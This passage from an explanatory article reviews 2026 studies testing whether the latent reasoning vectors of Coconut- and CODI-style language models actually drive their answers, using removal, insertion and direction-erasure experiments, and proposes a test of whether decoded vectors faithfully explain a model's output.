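The other way to test a translation is to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) applies this test to Coconut and CODI, using small GPT-2 models that produced six vectors. Neither method trains a decoder, but earlier researchers had found readable patterns in both. In Coconut, the vectors seemed to represent several possible paths and gradually settle on the right one. In CODI, the logit lens decoded some vectors into the correct intermediate results of a calculation, as if the model were storing its work in them.

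Aswal and colleagues looked for the same patterns in models that should not have them. Their most useful control replaced the vectors with learned placeholder inputs that stay the same for every question. The placeholder model had the same training stages as Coconut but could not feed a result back as its next input. It still showed Coconut's path-finding pattern. Its activations also yielded correct intermediate results more often than CODI's, although it solved fewer arithmetic problems.

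A variant of Coconut with partly mixed training stages showed the reverse of the path-finding pattern but still solved 96% of the problems. The pattern was therefore neither specific to latent reasoning nor necessary for good performance. In arithmetic, the order of the vectors also matched the order of the written steps much less closely after the first few steps in every model.

They then removed the vectors or placeholders and tested the models again.

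| Model | Path-finding, with / without | Arithmetic, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |
| Placeholders | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% / 91.8% | 30.8% / 39.1% |

Coconut and CODI needed their vectors for arithmetic but not for path-finding, where the readable pattern had looked most like a search. The mixed-stage model did better at arithmetic without its vectors, possibly because its training had included more practice at writing out steps.

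Removal can miss an influence if the model has another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore gave each model a different question, inserted the vectors from the original one, and measured

recovery = 1 − D(with inserted vectors) / D(without them)

where D is the distance between the model's output probabilities and those it gave for the original question. A recovery of 1 means that the insertion fully restored the original output. On path-finding problems, the vectors restored almost nothing. In arithmetic, inserting all six into Coconut or CODI restored more than inserting the activations from the original question did, so the vectors had a strong influence on the answer.

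To locate this influence, the researchers found the directions in each vector to which the model's error was most sensitive. Erasing these directions made the models worse at arithmetic, while erasing the same number of random directions had little effect. On path-finding problems, erasing the sensitive directions did not matter, but greatly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, though such strong amplification may push a model into states it would never normally reach. They did not establish what the sensitive directions mean, so the readable results may be in one part of the vector and the influence in another.

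### A more favourable reading

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied Coconut-style models with up to 8 billion parameters. They argue instead that the vectors are compressed but faithful records of the reasoning steps. A simple linear map could turn the vectors into close approximations of a model's activations when it writes the steps out. When they passed the vectors through the model's output layer, the most likely word matched the written step 38% of the time.

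Like a probe's success, these results do not show that the model uses the information. The experiments in which the researchers changed the vectors give more direct evidence about whether it does.

| Change | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first vector | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one that supports the correct answer | 21.5% |
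| Adjust an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Insert the vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written steps from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang, Bai and colleagues emphasise that small changes to early vectors can steer the answer. They chose those changes using the correct answer, so the experiment shows that the vectors can influence the model but doesn't show that their usual contents do. Removing every vector left 89.3% of the answers unchanged, which suggests that the model could usually answer from the question alone.

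The last two rows support the same conclusion. The model nearly always changed its answer when the researchers inserted another problem's written steps, but almost never when they inserted another problem's vectors. They respond that 48.3% of the inserted vectors moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% of the inserted texts. That is still fewer than half, and the movement was seldom large enough to change the answer. For these models, a perfect translation of the vectors would often describe something that the answer did not depend on.

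Removing the vectors had a much larger effect when Aswal and colleagues tested Coconut on arithmetic, so the result seems to vary with the model and its training. Neither study tested SELR, CoLT or DLR, where training the decoder may have changed how much the answer depends on the vectors.

Zhao and colleagues write that the usual tests of written reasoning have no direct counterpart for vectors, but these insertion experiments suggest a way to test the translation itself. A researcher could take a problem that the model answers correctly, like Tom's, and change the vectors until the decoded outward speed is 12 miles per hour instead of 10. The decoded steps should then give 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 / 6 = 6. If the model's answer also changed from 5 to 6, even though the question still gave the speed as 10, the model would probably be using the same information that the decoder reads. If the decoded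 steps changed but the answer stayed at 5, the translation would be readable but would not explain the answer.
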